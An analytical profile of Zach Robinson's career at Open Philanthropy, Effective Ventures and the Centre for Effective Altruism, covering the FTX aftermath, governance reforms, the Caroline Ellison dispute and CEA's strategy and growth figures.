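# Zach Robinson: Open Philanthropy, Effective Ventures, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

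## Who is Zach Robinson, and what did he do before 2023?

Zachary (Zach) Robinson is the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences, an online forum and support for local groups in the effective altruism movement. He took the job in February 2024, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* page still listed him in it in late November 2026. His background is in consulting, grantmaking and running organisations. His posts so far:

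- Before November 2019: consultant at Bain and Company, then director of product and strategy at the startup Ivy Research Council
- November 2019 to the start of 2023: research fellow, later chief of staff, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy
- From January 2023: chief executive, at first on an interim basis, of the charity Effective Ventures US
- 2023 to January 2026: trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the board of the AI company Anthropic
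- From February 2024: chief executive of CEA

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible with a given amount of time and money. Its followers try to compare problems before committing to one, which has led them to an odd-looking mix of causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives poverty, factory farming and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) as examples.

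Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of this work. It began inside GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving says it has directed more than $5 billion since 2014. In 2025, it directed over $900 million from Good Ventures and over $250 million from other donors. It was much smaller around the time Robinson worked there. In a recruitment notice for the team he had joined, Open Philanthropy reported having 40 staff and giving over $250 million a year. Staff divided the grants into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing included health aid, scientific research and farm animal welfare, while Global Catastrophic Risks included pandemics and advanced AI. Robinson's documented work was in Global Health and Wellbeing.

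In those years CEA was legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), the joint name for two separate charities, EV US and EV UK. EV also housed the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects. It was their fiscal sponsor, which means that the projects sat inside EV's legal entities and EV held their money and bore their legal risks. EV's boards explained that it had two charities because donors generally get tax relief only for gifts to a charity in their own country. The projects had their own brands and leaders, and many people in the movement thought they were separate organisations. Because they legally weren't, a claim arising from one project's grant was a problem for the charity that held the other projects' money too.

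Older documents are hard to follow because, until shortly before Robinson joined EV, "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) could mean the community-building project, either of the two charities, or both charities together. The charities then took the Effective Ventures name, a change their boards likened to Google becoming Alphabet, and the project kept the name CEA. Robinson has run both the project and one of the renamed charities.

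FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor with personal ties to the movement. In the polemic *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), the critic Émile P. Torres traces the relationship to a 2012 lunch between Bankman-Fried and William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found EA. A decade later, MacAskill was on the board of EV UK. He and Nick Beckstead, a trustee of both charities, had ties to the FTX Foundation and its Future Fund, which gave away the exchange's money. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and proved to be a fraud, and the two men withdrew from EV's decisions about it. Robinson has since estimated, without giving a breakdown, that core EA institutions lost tens of millions of dollars, years of people's work and a good deal of public trust.

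### From consulting to grantmaking

Robinson is an alumnus of Deep Springs College, a tiny two-year college on a ranch in California, and has a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science from Stanford. Both facts come from a short biography Open Philanthropy published after he joined. He also worked at Bain and at Ivy Research Council (now Veris Insights), but his published biographies give little more than his job titles there.

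In *Zachary Robinson*, a first-person profile on effective altruism's introductory website, Robinson wrote that he liked the variety of consulting but was not motivated by helping already wealthy companies make millions more. He recalled that a friend from college then suggested a research job at Open Philanthropy. The idea surprised him, since he did not think of himself as a researcher and knew nothing about global health and development, but the friend thought his skills from consulting and a startup would carry over. Robinson also recalled that effective altruism appealed to him because he found people who thought that distance should not decide whose life matters, that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and that one should question one's own assumptions. He was not drawn to it by any particular cause.

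The profile sits above sign-up links for a course and a newsletter. It is there to recruit people, so it probably makes the story neater than it was. The admission of ignorance is still believable, because Open Philanthropy was hiring people who could move between subjects. It hired Peter Favaloro in the same month as Robinson, for similar work under the same title. Favaloro had studied the economics of public goods and analysed currency markets at the investment firm Bridgewater.

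Some of Robinson's early work was on immigration and housing policy. He noticed that zoning rules and barriers to migration do similar damage, because both keep people out of places where they could earn more and live better.

### Choosing a cause: air pollution in South Asia

His team's main task was to find new areas for Open Philanthropy to fund. Otis Reid, another research fellow on this work, explained in Devex's *Open Philanthropy launches programs for South Asia, global aid work* that much of the value in giving comes from picking the right causes, more than from picking the right grants within them. Favaloro said researchers start with a question, such as how much harm air pollution does in South Asia and how much a grantmaker could reduce it, then read the key papers, talk to experts and build simple models. They also have to decide how to value better health against higher income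 so that they can compare air pollution with other problems.

In June 2021, Open Philanthropy published *South Asian Air Quality*, a good example of its method. Staff called it a "medium investigation", a fairly brief look that helps them decide what to investigate further.

They began with the size of the problem. South Asia has more than 1.8 billion people, and in 2019 the average person there breathed air with 78.2 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, against a World Health Organization standard of 10. Published estimates attributed 71.4 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year in the region to air pollution, nearly 3 per cent of the world's total from all causes. A DALY is roughly one lost year of healthy life.

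Staff could not rerun that calculation because the group behind it had not released its data and code, so they reviewed the underlying research instead. Fine particles plausibly cause heart disease and stroke by inflaming and damaging blood vessels, and economists' natural experiments also suggested real effects on mortality. But some old animal studies had found no effect on mortality, and the published results looked somewhat lopsided, as they do when studies with weak findings go unpublished. Staff concluded that they would probably not cut the estimate by more than half.

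The staff next considered how much philanthropists had neglected the problem. By one estimate, philanthropists spent about $7 million on South Asian air quality in 2019, up from $1 million in 2015. Climate funders spent far more on cutting emissions in India, but their aims overlap only partly with health. For example, scrubbers that remove sulphur from power-station smoke help people's lungs but, as far as the staff knew, do nothing for the climate. The Indian government had set up a fund of roughly $609 million for air pollution in large cities, and staff thought governments were probably the biggest spenders.

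Then they asked whether grants could meet the organisation's "1,000x" bar, which required roughly a thousand dollars of benefit for every dollar spent. They valued a DALY at $50,000, which put the region's losses at about $3.6 trillion a year. A budget of $20 million a year would have to produce $20 billion of benefit. If the grants led to part of the problem being solved ten years sooner, that part would need to be only about 0.06 per cent of the whole, because the full losses over ten years come to about $36 trillion.

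That is the weakest part of the method, though it sounds easy. Staff admitted that people have little intuition about whether a grant programme solves 0.06 per cent of a problem or 0.006 per cent. Their example of coal scrubbers has the same problem. They estimated that paying for scrubbers at selected Indian power plants would return about 1,960 times the cost, if $615 million was the right price. Other sources put the price more than ten times higher, which would reduce the return to below 200 times the cost, well under the bar. Most of what a foundation could usefully fund was information and advice for governments, and staff expected the effects of that to be hard to predict. They also worried about Indian restrictions on foreign grants and about displacing other donors who were about to enter the field.

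No author's name appears on the investigation, so Robinson's share in the analysis is not on record, but his part in the first grants is documented. In February 2021 he and Alexander Berger, who later became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive, were the grant investigators for $410,000 to an Indian research group, according to Open Philanthropy's *Council on Energy, Environment, and Water* grant page. They had the same role in a $228,000 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Indian Institute of Technology Delhi*. The money went towards a network of cheap air quality sensors, a three-year collaboration that also involved Joshua Apte of the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million in all for the collaboration. It removed its cost-effectiveness estimate for the sensors from the published investigation because it was using the material to hire someone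 to run the programme, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to set the air quality programme's strategy and make its grants. It chose Santosh Harish, one of the experts its staff had consulted for the 2021 investigation. He started in January 2022, and according to Coefficient Giving's *Santosh Harish* page he now leads a broader Air Quality Fund and also works on lead exposure. Air quality and a programme on global aid were the organisation's first new causes in more than five years, according to a Devex report quoted by Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had judged in its 2021 investigation that an air quality programme could very likely spend at least $25 million a year about as cost-effectively as its other grants. The grant records support Robinson's claim that he "helped to identify" the cause.

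### Criminal justice reform and the chief of staff job

Robinson has written that he briefly managed Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform programme, which worked to reduce incarceration in the United States. The programme made hundreds of grants over six years, totalling more than $130 million. In November 2021, Robinson and Berger announced in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that the programme was leaving Open Philanthropy and that its team, Chloe Cockburn and Jesse Rothman, would continue the work at a new organisation called Just Impact.

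The main reason for the split was cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy had come to think that charities working in the poorest countries, such as those that hand out bednets against malaria, did more good per dollar than many programmes for citizens of rich countries. Robinson and Berger still announced about $50 million over three and a half years to start Just Impact, although a strict reading of their argument implied that this money should go to bednets too. They said that the team had done impressive work, had attracted other major donors and needed a smooth transition to attract more. They also wanted to test a model in which Open Philanthropy starts programmes and later makes them independent. These reasons are sensible but much harder to quantify than the comparison that prompted the split.

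Open Philanthropy named Robinson as the only investigator of the Just Impact grant, which it now records as $52 million, many times the size of the two sensor grants that also name him. It is less clear how much of the decision to part with the programme was his, since the organisation had been discussing a different structure for more than a year.

As chief of staff he had a broader and less visible job. When he moved to EV, its boards wrote that he had managed communications teams, helped set policies for the whole organisation and worked to find new causes in global health and wellbeing. The Centre for Effective Altruism's later biography gives him a slightly larger role, saying that he also managed grantmaking teams, "developed" the policies and "identified" the new causes. The earlier wording better fits the record on air quality, where he was plainly one of several people involved.

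In 2022, his last year at Open Philanthropy, Robinson led the search for someone to run a new grantmaking programme, which would support effective altruism projects with a focus on global health and wellbeing. That July, he announced in *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)* that James Snowden would take the post. Robinson was thus already helping to decide how Open Philanthropy would fund the movement's growth.

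Robinson's largest claim about this period is that he "built and led teams who directed hundreds of millions of dollars in grants". He is the only source for this, but it is plausible, since Reid (2021), in *New Roles in Global Health and Wellbeing*, put Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grants at more than $200 million in 2020. However, leading teams that direct money is not the same as choosing where it goes, and the grants that name him as an investigator total much less.

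Berger writes in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Robinson remained chief of staff until the beginning of 2023. He then left to become interim chief executive of EV US, about two months after FTX failed.

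## How did he lead Effective Ventures US after FTX collapsed?

Robinson became EV US's first chief executive in January 2023. Until FTX failed, volunteer trustees made EV's main decisions, and the heads of about a dozen projects reported directly to them. The projects had little in common. They included a careers service, a magazine, a research centre on AI policy and a conference venue near Oxford. The trustees worked longer hours than most charity trustees, but each project still got little of their time.

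EV had few specialists to help them. By Robinson's account, its projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, yet in mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered the British side. That year, some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but never paid. In effect, they were drawing on EV's general funds, which nobody had allotted to them, and EV had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money. Robinson later called this embarrassing and a clear mistake.

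After FTX collapsed, the trustees had to answer journalists, check each project's finances and prepare for lawyers and regulators. Effective Ventures conceded that boards should not have to act as managers. In mid-November 2022 it made Howie Lempel, the head of 80,000 Hours, interim chief executive of EV UK. It did not announce this until January, when it also announced Robinson's appointment, and it apologised for the delay.

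Rebecca Kagan, then a trustee of EV US, said the project leads still ran their projects, so the head of Giving What We Can would be to blame if it chose a bad strategy. She said Robinson and Lempel, the new chief executives, handled issues affecting several projects, such as the legal response to FTX and the structure of the charities, and could set policies for all the projects. By her account, the boards remained responsible for everything, including any poor choice of leader, and they, rather than the chief executives, still oversaw most project leads' work.

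Robinson ran the American charity and Lempel the British one, but they worked out many policies together, and Robinson recalled that they rarely disagreed. This makes it hard to say which results were his. He has said that colleagues carried out some reforms without much involvement from him, and that EV had begun others before he arrived. He also found that he spent little time on FTX itself and much more on problems that the crisis had exposed, such as finding trustees and senior staff.

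### The settlement and the two inquiries

In December 2023 Robinson announced that both charities had settled with the FTX estate, the bankruptcy administration trying to recover FTX's money. Together they paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so EV's projects could tell new donors that their gifts would not pay for the settlement.

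Other recipients paid back less. Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, has pointed to Lightcone, another organisation that the FTX Future Fund supported. Lightcone received about $4.2 million and returned about $1.7 million, and Chen thinks it may have spent another $0.6 million on lawyers. Together, those sums are about 55 per cent of the grant, whereas EV repaid 100 per cent, not counting its legal fees. The two cases may have differed legally, and EV had more to lose from a long fight because about a dozen projects were exposed. The money had also come from a fraud with many victims, so repaying all of it was easy to defend, though expensive.

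EV had meanwhile hired the law firm Mintz to find out what its people had known about the fraud at FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had been aware of the fraud. Legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting staff time. EV has published only the main finding. Robinson said that publishing further details could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with its lawyers.

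People at EV could have been unaware of Bankman-Fried's crimes and still have ignored good reasons to distrust him. *Time* magazine had reported that EA leaders received repeated warnings about him years before the collapse, and Mintz's published finding does not cover what anyone at EV did with such warnings.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, ran a separate inquiry into EV UK. It found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It found some weak processes, but noted that the charity had since strengthened its finance and legal teams. Robinson stressed that EV had made these changes before the Commission reported. But Lempel and his successor, Rob Gledhill, ran EV UK, so the inquiry is only indirect evidence about Robinson's leadership of EV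 US.

### What EV changed

By 2024, everyone who had been on either board when FTX collapsed had left. Some could contribute little because they were recused from all FTX matters. Others were exhausted or disagreed with EV's leadership, and one left after an allegation of sexual misconduct. The allegation also led EV to rewrite its harassment policies. When choosing new trustees, EV gave more weight to integrity and operational experience, checked references and social media, and let project leads object to finalists.

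One new trustee, Anna Weldon, was director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy, Robinson's former employer, when she joined the EV US board in February 2024. She later became CEA's chief operating officer under Robinson. He argued that trustees needed to know the effective altruism movement well to make good decisions about it, but acknowledged that people who know it well are more likely to have conflicts of interest.

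EV also began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. It kept a list of people whose money it would not take, and at least one project decided not to approach a possible donor as a result. When Robinson described the system in 2024, EV had not returned any donations because of it. He doubted that the checks would have caught FTX. The screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had no such record when EV took his money. Robinson thought that only an expert financial audit could have found the fraud.

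The new budget rules were probably the more useful protection. EV set conditions on when projects could spend money and required them to keep enough in reserve to avoid a disorderly closure. These rules help whether a donor has committed crimes or has just run out of money. A reader of Robinson's 2024 account pointed out that cryptocurrency prices were falling anyway, so FTX's giving might have shrunk sharply even if the company had been honest.

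### Closing the umbrella

When Robinson announced the settlement, he also announced that EV would wind down. All of its projects would spin out into their own legal entities, which he expected to take one to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They differed so much in how much risk they would accept that any common policy annoyed somebody, and leaving would free them from one another's legal risks. Robinson still saw a use for fiscal sponsors, but he thought it better to start a new one than to repair EV.

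Separating the organisations from Effective Ventures was slow and expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended $990,000 for EV US towards the cost of CEA's departure, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) lists a corresponding grant of $460,000 to EV UK. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, left on 31 August 2024. 80,000 Hours has also left. By February 2026 only CEA, which now includes the grantmaker EA Funds, was still part of Effective Ventures. Oscar Howie, CEA's chief of staff, confirmed this in an exchange with Chen on the forum page *All of Austin's Comments + Replies*. The wind-down had by then overrun the longer of Robinson's two estimates.

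Robinson may still be running EV US. He kept the post when he became head of CEA in February 2024, but passed many of his duties to Gledhill. He acknowledged that one person should ideally not run both a charity and a project inside it, because of the workload and the conflicts of interest. EV had looked for a replacement for a long time but found no one with both operations experience and enough knowledge of EA. It does not appear to have announced a successor since. Howie wrote that EV's structure requires a chief executive in each country, so Robinson probably still had the title in early 2026.

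### Was EV right to restrict what its people could say?

After the collapse, EV's staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement related to FTX. EV loosened the rule slightly in late December 2022 and considerably in February 2023, when it limited the requirement to comments on EV's relationship with FTX or its legal structure. Robinson inherited the policy and mostly deferred to colleagues who knew more about it. He later thought deferring might itself have been a mistake.

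EV had good reasons to be careful at first. It did not know what Mintz would find. It could not quickly say how much FTX money it had, because the money had come from several sources, was split between two charities and was partly spent. Its lawyers repeatedly warned that public statements carried serious legal risk, and a bankruptcy estate has a strong incentive to use a careless remark. If MacAskill said the wrong thing, it could also harm projects that had no wish to discuss FTX, such as the magazine and the careers service.

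Even explaining the situation to staff was difficult. British law protects fewer communications between lawyers and clients than American law does, while lawsuits are more common in the United States. EV feared that if its two charities shared information, it would have only the weaker British protection while facing the higher American risk of being sued.

Robinson has written that the policy made it much harder for the community to understand what had happened and reduced trust in EA's leaders, though he remains very unsure whether adopting it was a mistake. MacAskill tried several times to publish something about FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. Some staff stayed quiet even after the rules had loosened because they were frightened or confused. Kagan and another trustee planned to explain the policy in public, but both resigned soon afterwards. Robinson meant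 to finish their drafts but prioritized other work.

Following their lawyers' advice in November 2022 was sensible, because the trustees had little legal experience and no time to acquire any. How long EV kept the policy is harder to defend. Robinson says that he and his colleagues were fairly confident all along that it was too strict, and that when they pressed outside lawyers to explain their advice, it often turned out to be too broad. They were too overworked to press more often. But Robinson thinks EV should have hired more people early on, even if some urgent problems had to wait, so by his own account EV could have loosened the rules sooner.

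The silence may have helped EV avoid larger claims, though nobody knows how many lawsuits it prevented. EV still repaid all the FTX money it received in 2022.

### Should there have been a public investigation?

Many people in the movement wanted an inquiry that went further than Mintz's. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publicly asked why EA had not held an investigation and postmortem. Kagan, who had left the EV US board after disagreements with EV and EA's leaders, called for an external investigation with public results. Both were mainly interested in how EA's leaders had dealt with Bankman-Fried, a broader question than whether anyone knew of his crimes.

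Robinson answered in 2024 that he doubted an investigation would restore trust by establishing who had behaved badly, or that a different kind would help EA organisations avoid similar failures. Courts and journalists had already made a great deal public, so he thought an investigator would need private information to add much. The people who had it faced legal and reputational risks and would probably talk only in confidence. The investigator would then have to publish anonymous findings with little detail, which he thought would not restore trust. He added that sceptics would not believe an investigator from within EA, while an outsider would struggle to understand the community well enough to convince it.

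This is a good argument against a public inquiry into who was to blame, but a much weaker one against an inquiry into what went wrong, because the latter can use confidential evidence. Robinson himself mentioned the aviation industry's "blameless" postmortems, which look for failures in a system and do not try to punish anyone. An investigator could report, for example, that warnings about a donor had reached several organisations and that none had a duty to pass them on, without naming anyone.

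His point about outsiders also conflicts somewhat with EV's reliance on Mintz, itself an outside firm. Mintz had already collected a large amount of private evidence, so part of the difficulty was that EV had paid for an investigation it could not publish. EV had good legal reasons not to publish while the estate's claims were open, but those reasons do not show that a second inquiry, with different promises to its witnesses, would have failed. Robinson may still be right that a second inquiry would have cost too much for what it found. But he was running both EV US and CEA at the time, and he had said that people from those organisations would not be credible investigators of them, so people who wanted an inquiry had the same reason to doubt his view that one was unnecessary.

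### Experience or commitment to the cause?

Robinson's time at EV strengthened his belief that EA organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and "value alignment", their term for sharing the movement's aims. He thought alignment mattered more in some jobs than others. Someone choosing between causes at Open Philanthropy had to care about helping as many people as possible, wherever they lived, because that affected their conclusions, while an accountant could follow established practice. Lawyers fell in between, so he recommended employing in-house lawyers who understood the organisation's aims and could question the advice of outside specialists.

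A former colleague had agreed with Robinson and wanted EV to hire more outside experts. To support the case, the colleague listed every major problem they knew of at EV and noted whether experts from outside EA had helped. To the colleague's dismay, experts had done better in some cases and people from within EA in about as many others. Another person who did a similar exercise also found mixed results. Robinson replied that their views might be compatible, since he only wanted expertise to count for more than it did, and that the hard part was knowing in advance which situations called for it.

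The tallies count against him but are far from decisive. Neither person published the list of cases, so nobody else can check their scoring. Another reader objected that an expert who arrives during a crisis has to work with systems that insiders built and may do badly for that reason, while the same person could have done better if hired two years earlier.

Robinson's time at EV also provides evidence both for and against relying on experienced professionals. His best example in favour is that an experienced finance team would probably have stopped projects from spending promised money. But the outside lawyers were experts too, and he found that they varied widely in quality and that some of their advice was too broad. When EV tried to replace him, it could not find a candidate who knew enough about EA. The case for experience is convincing in finance, where the right procedures are well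 known, but much less so for the people running the organisation.

### The dispute over Caroline Ellison

In 2026 Robinson had to decide how CEA should treat Caroline Ellison, who had helped cause the crisis. She ran Alameda Research, the trading firm that secretly received billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. She pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy and went to prison (Derschowitz, 2026, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*). On 11 September 2026, Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she had taken a job at Manifund. "Carol" was Ellison, who had been working under that name since a trial period began in July and had been a full-time employee since 10 August.

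Ellison's job was to improve Manifund's platform and research how to direct charitable money. Chen wrote that he believed in redemption, felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund for supporting his earlier work, and needed capable staff. Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth five to six figures. She wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her. Some early commenters were scathing. One predicted damage to other EA organisations, and another asked whether Chen had considered any other candidates.

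Robinson's statement is undated, but he must have posted it between the announcement on 11 September and 10 October, when it was already online. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported the hire weeks later, on 23 November, and described "considerable uproar" over it.

Robinson wrote that he believed in second chances and mentioned his time managing Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme, but he objected to Ellison taking this job at this time. She had gone very quickly from prison for financial crimes to a role with influence over money and philanthropy, and he thought she had not yet earned that trust. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA, regardless of the effect on CEA's reputation. He also blamed Chen and Ellison for making a decision on their own that affected many others.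 One lesson he drew from EV was that the community had trusted people too easily and too fast, and he feared that Manifund was doing so again.

The rule about finance jobs is sound and easy to apply. Robinson argued less convincingly that Ellison's willingness to take the job suggested she was not on track to regain trust. She had found an employer who knew her history and wanted her, and people leaving prison usually have few offers to choose from. Working for two months under a false name was a better reason for concern, since users and donors could not know who was handling their business. Chen admitted that this had compromised Manifund's transparency but still defended it.

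Robinson said that nobody runs EA and that Manifund was free to hire whoever it liked. But for the foreseeable future, CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, including recruiting booths at CEA events. CEA was entitled to impose this limited penalty.

Austin Chen thanked Robinson for speaking up and called CEA's actions "entirely reasonable". He apologised for making life harder for CEA and hoped to regain its trust one day, but he did not offer to reverse the hire. He also argued that Manifund, which had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million in a year, was too small to represent the movement.

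Manifund is also still in court with the FTX estate, over a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund. It had already distributed most of the money to charities and has offered to return the rest. Chen estimated that Manifund had only about $400,000 of its own to spend freely. He was considering a large personal donation to help resolve the lawsuit, though he worried that most people would not want to work with Manifund even if it repaid the full amount.

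## What has he tried to do as head of the Centre for Effective Altruism?

EV's boards announced on 28 December 2023 that Robinson would be CEA's next chief executive. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023), a three-person search committee considered hundreds of candidates and gave dozens of them work tests, which it marked blind. Robinson, who was running EV US, took no part in the decision. He started in mid-February 2024.

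Some people thought the search had wasted time. A critic on the EA Forum, CEA's discussion site, complained that the committee had interviewed more than 50 people and put about 20 through work trials, then chosen the insider whom any well-informed person would have named at the start. A committee member partly agreed, saying that Robinson had been among the five to ten most promising candidates from the beginning, so the committee had probably spent too much time, but was unsure how much shorter the process should have been. The committee could not know in advance that an early favourite would win, but much of the time spent on the search came from unsuccessful applicants.

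Another commenter welcomed the appointment but worried about Robinson's ties to Open Philanthropy, which was CEA's main funder and his former employer. The commenter wrote that Robinson was probably still friends with its leaders, which would make CEA less independent in its thinking and could make it harder for a board to remove him if he did badly. The commenter had a similar worry about his role at Anthropic.

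### The case for principles over causes

The board had been open to a change of direction, but in August 2024 Robinson explained why CEA would stay "principles-first", promoting EA's general principles above any single cause.

He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means that saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten. People with a scout mindset try to find out what is true instead of defending what they already think. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, even if they are far away or very different from us. The last principle, recognition of trade-offs, is needed because time and money are limited.

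Robinson thinks the value of effective altruism (EA) lies in asking how best to help others and in having good tools for working out an answer. He wrote that "EA is not AI safety", and that it is not longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority) or effective giving. Many people ask how best to help before they care about any particular problem, and he worried that a campaign about one cause would never reach them. He also argued that a community built on principles can change course as the world changes. A community focused only on AI safety would be worse at handling later problems, such as whether digital minds have feelings that matter. People working on different causes also learn from each other. For example, AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards.

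Robinson uses his own history as part of the argument. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, which he then saw as a delusion of privileged men in the technology industry. He changed his mind after many hours of talking to people at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere in EA who shared his principles, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He now gives AI much more weight than other existential risks. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining EA. The survey is decent evidence that people in EA change their minds, but they might do so because the arguments are good or because other causes offer more jobs, money and prestige.

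Robinson argued that some organisations should promote effective altruism's principles, and that CEA was well placed to be one of them. He did not claim that this was clearly better than building up one field at a time. Specialists gain expertise and contacts, and in a large mixed community a scandal in AI safety can hurt people who work on animal welfare.

### How CEA still chooses between causes

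CEA cannot avoid ranking causes, because it has to decide who speaks at its conferences. In 2023, a third of main-stage content at EA Global, its main conference series, covered topics common to all causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent was about existential risk, 21 per cent about global health and development, and 15 per cent about animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that it could get too much.

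Robinson acknowledged three influences on these priorities. The first was CEA's staff, who most often chose existential risk as a priority in an informal survey in 2023. The second was funding. Most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that works on global catastrophic risks, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. The third was the advice of people who had thought a lot about comparing causes. He was uneasy about relying on this advice, because CEA might survey one leaders' meeting, invite more existential risk specialists to the next because of the results, and so get the same answer again.

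Robinson argued that CEA should not simply copy the priorities of the whole community. Some people have thought harder about the question than others, and CEA exists to improve the world, with the community as its "team, not its customers". When a reader pressed him, he said that CEA should probably treat the community's views as one piece of evidence among many, giving more weight to people who had thought more about the question.

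These sources are less independent than they look. As one commenter pointed out, what CEA can get funding for affects who wants to work there, and the staff then choose which experts to trust. The funder may therefore have influenced all three. Open Philanthropy also funded some of the costs of CEA's departure from EV, and classed those grants as work on global catastrophic risks. Robinson wanted more varied funding because of this dependence. Being open about the problem was better than pretending that CEA was neutral, but it did not make CEA less dependent.

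### Were the principles too vague?

A forum user called Arepo said that the four principles sounded nice but gave no idea of what CEA would do. This is only partly fair, because Robinson had given examples. CEA does not accept or reject forum posts according to their cause, and it admits people with unusual priorities to its conferences if they can make a good case for their work. But CEA cannot work out from the principles how much stage time to give AI, which is what many of its critics most wanted to know.

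Arepo also wanted transparency on the list, and another reader wanted "collaborative spirit", a principle on EA's introductory website that calls for honesty and integrity and rejects the idea that the ends justify the means. Robinson had already explained in a footnote that he considered integrity extremely important but less distinctive of EA, since many other communities would also claim it. Leaving it out makes sense if the list is only a definition, but CEA also considers how well applicants understand and practise EA's principles when it admits them to conferences, where integrity matters a great deal. It was odd to leave integrity to a footnote less than two years after FTX collapsed.

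The phrase about customers annoyed people too. One reader replied that CEA mostly provides services to the community, so its members are customers in the way that parishioners are customers of a church. Someone from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, added that CEA has much of its power because the community trusts it to act on the community's behalf. Others thought CEA had more freedom, at least over its conferences, because anyone who disliked them could organise their own.

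By contrast, 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI. Oscar Howie, Robinson's chief of staff, responded that CEA's approach had not changed. The decision was consistent with Robinson's earlier argument that several organisations, including 80,000 Hours, should try a variety of approaches. It also left CEA with more of the work of keeping EA broad, while most of CEA's funding still came from a team focused on catastrophic risks.

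### The stewardship strategy

In March 2025, Robinson and Howie published a strategy for the next two years. CEA had mainly provided infrastructure such as conferences and the forum. Under the new strategy, it would practise "stewardship", which meant taking more responsibility for EA's direction. They insisted that this was not ownership, and that others could lead or compete with CEA. But if something important needed doing, CEA's staff should feel "heroic responsibility" for getting it done.

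The strategy aimed to make the community larger, improve EA's reputation, find more sources of money for EA projects and strengthen CEA itself. Robinson had put growth aside in 2024 to repair the organisation. Between 2021 and 2023 CEA's annual spending had risen from $6.9 million to $25.1 million, while its staff had grown only from 24 to 34. In 2024 it hired more than 20 people but still cut spending by $5.9 million, mostly by running cheaper events.

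Robinson and Howie gave two reasons for pursuing growth. More people would use EA's principles in their careers and donations, and rising numbers would show funders and the public that EA was recovering from FTX. The second reason is risky because it gives CEA an incentive to do whatever raises the numbers. They knew this, and promised not to pursue "growth at all costs" or to treat the figures as the real goal.

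CEA had planned to leave EV since January 2024. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, it said that running its own operations and legal entities would suit its goals better. 80,000 Hours had finished leaving by May 2025, setting up a British nonprofit for its services and a separate charity to handle donations (80,000 Hours, 2025). CEA had intended to leave together with EA Funds, but its departure was delayed, so the two merged inside EV in July 2025 instead. *Building sustainable momentum* (Robinson and Howie, 2026) gave a new target of early to mid-2026 for leaving.

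### Did the community grow?

CEA aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 per cent in 2025 and reported 20 to 25 per cent. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, explained how it counted. They sorted people into tiers according to what they had done that year:

| Tier | Example of what counts | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
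| Actively involved | Attending a community-organised EAGx conference | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Actualising impact | Holding a "high-impact" job after recently using a CEA programme | About 2,250 | About 2,700 | 20% |

The clearest success was EA Global. Attendance rose from 2,294 to 2,943 people, while average satisfaction went up and the cost per person went down. CEA says it did not lower its standards for admission. CEA moved one event to New York and sent more emails encouraging people to sign up, which evidently raised attendance.

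The figure for the first tier is the largest but the least informative. About 9,200 more people than in 2024 viewed at least three pages of EA's introductory website, which could account for most of the 11,000 extra people in that tier. CEA cannot identify these visitors, so it had to guess how many it had counted twice. Its costs for the tier also rose by somewhere between 24 and 59 per cent, although it attributes much of that to work on EA's reputation. The first three tiers also overlap, because anyone in a higher tier automatically counts in those below it.

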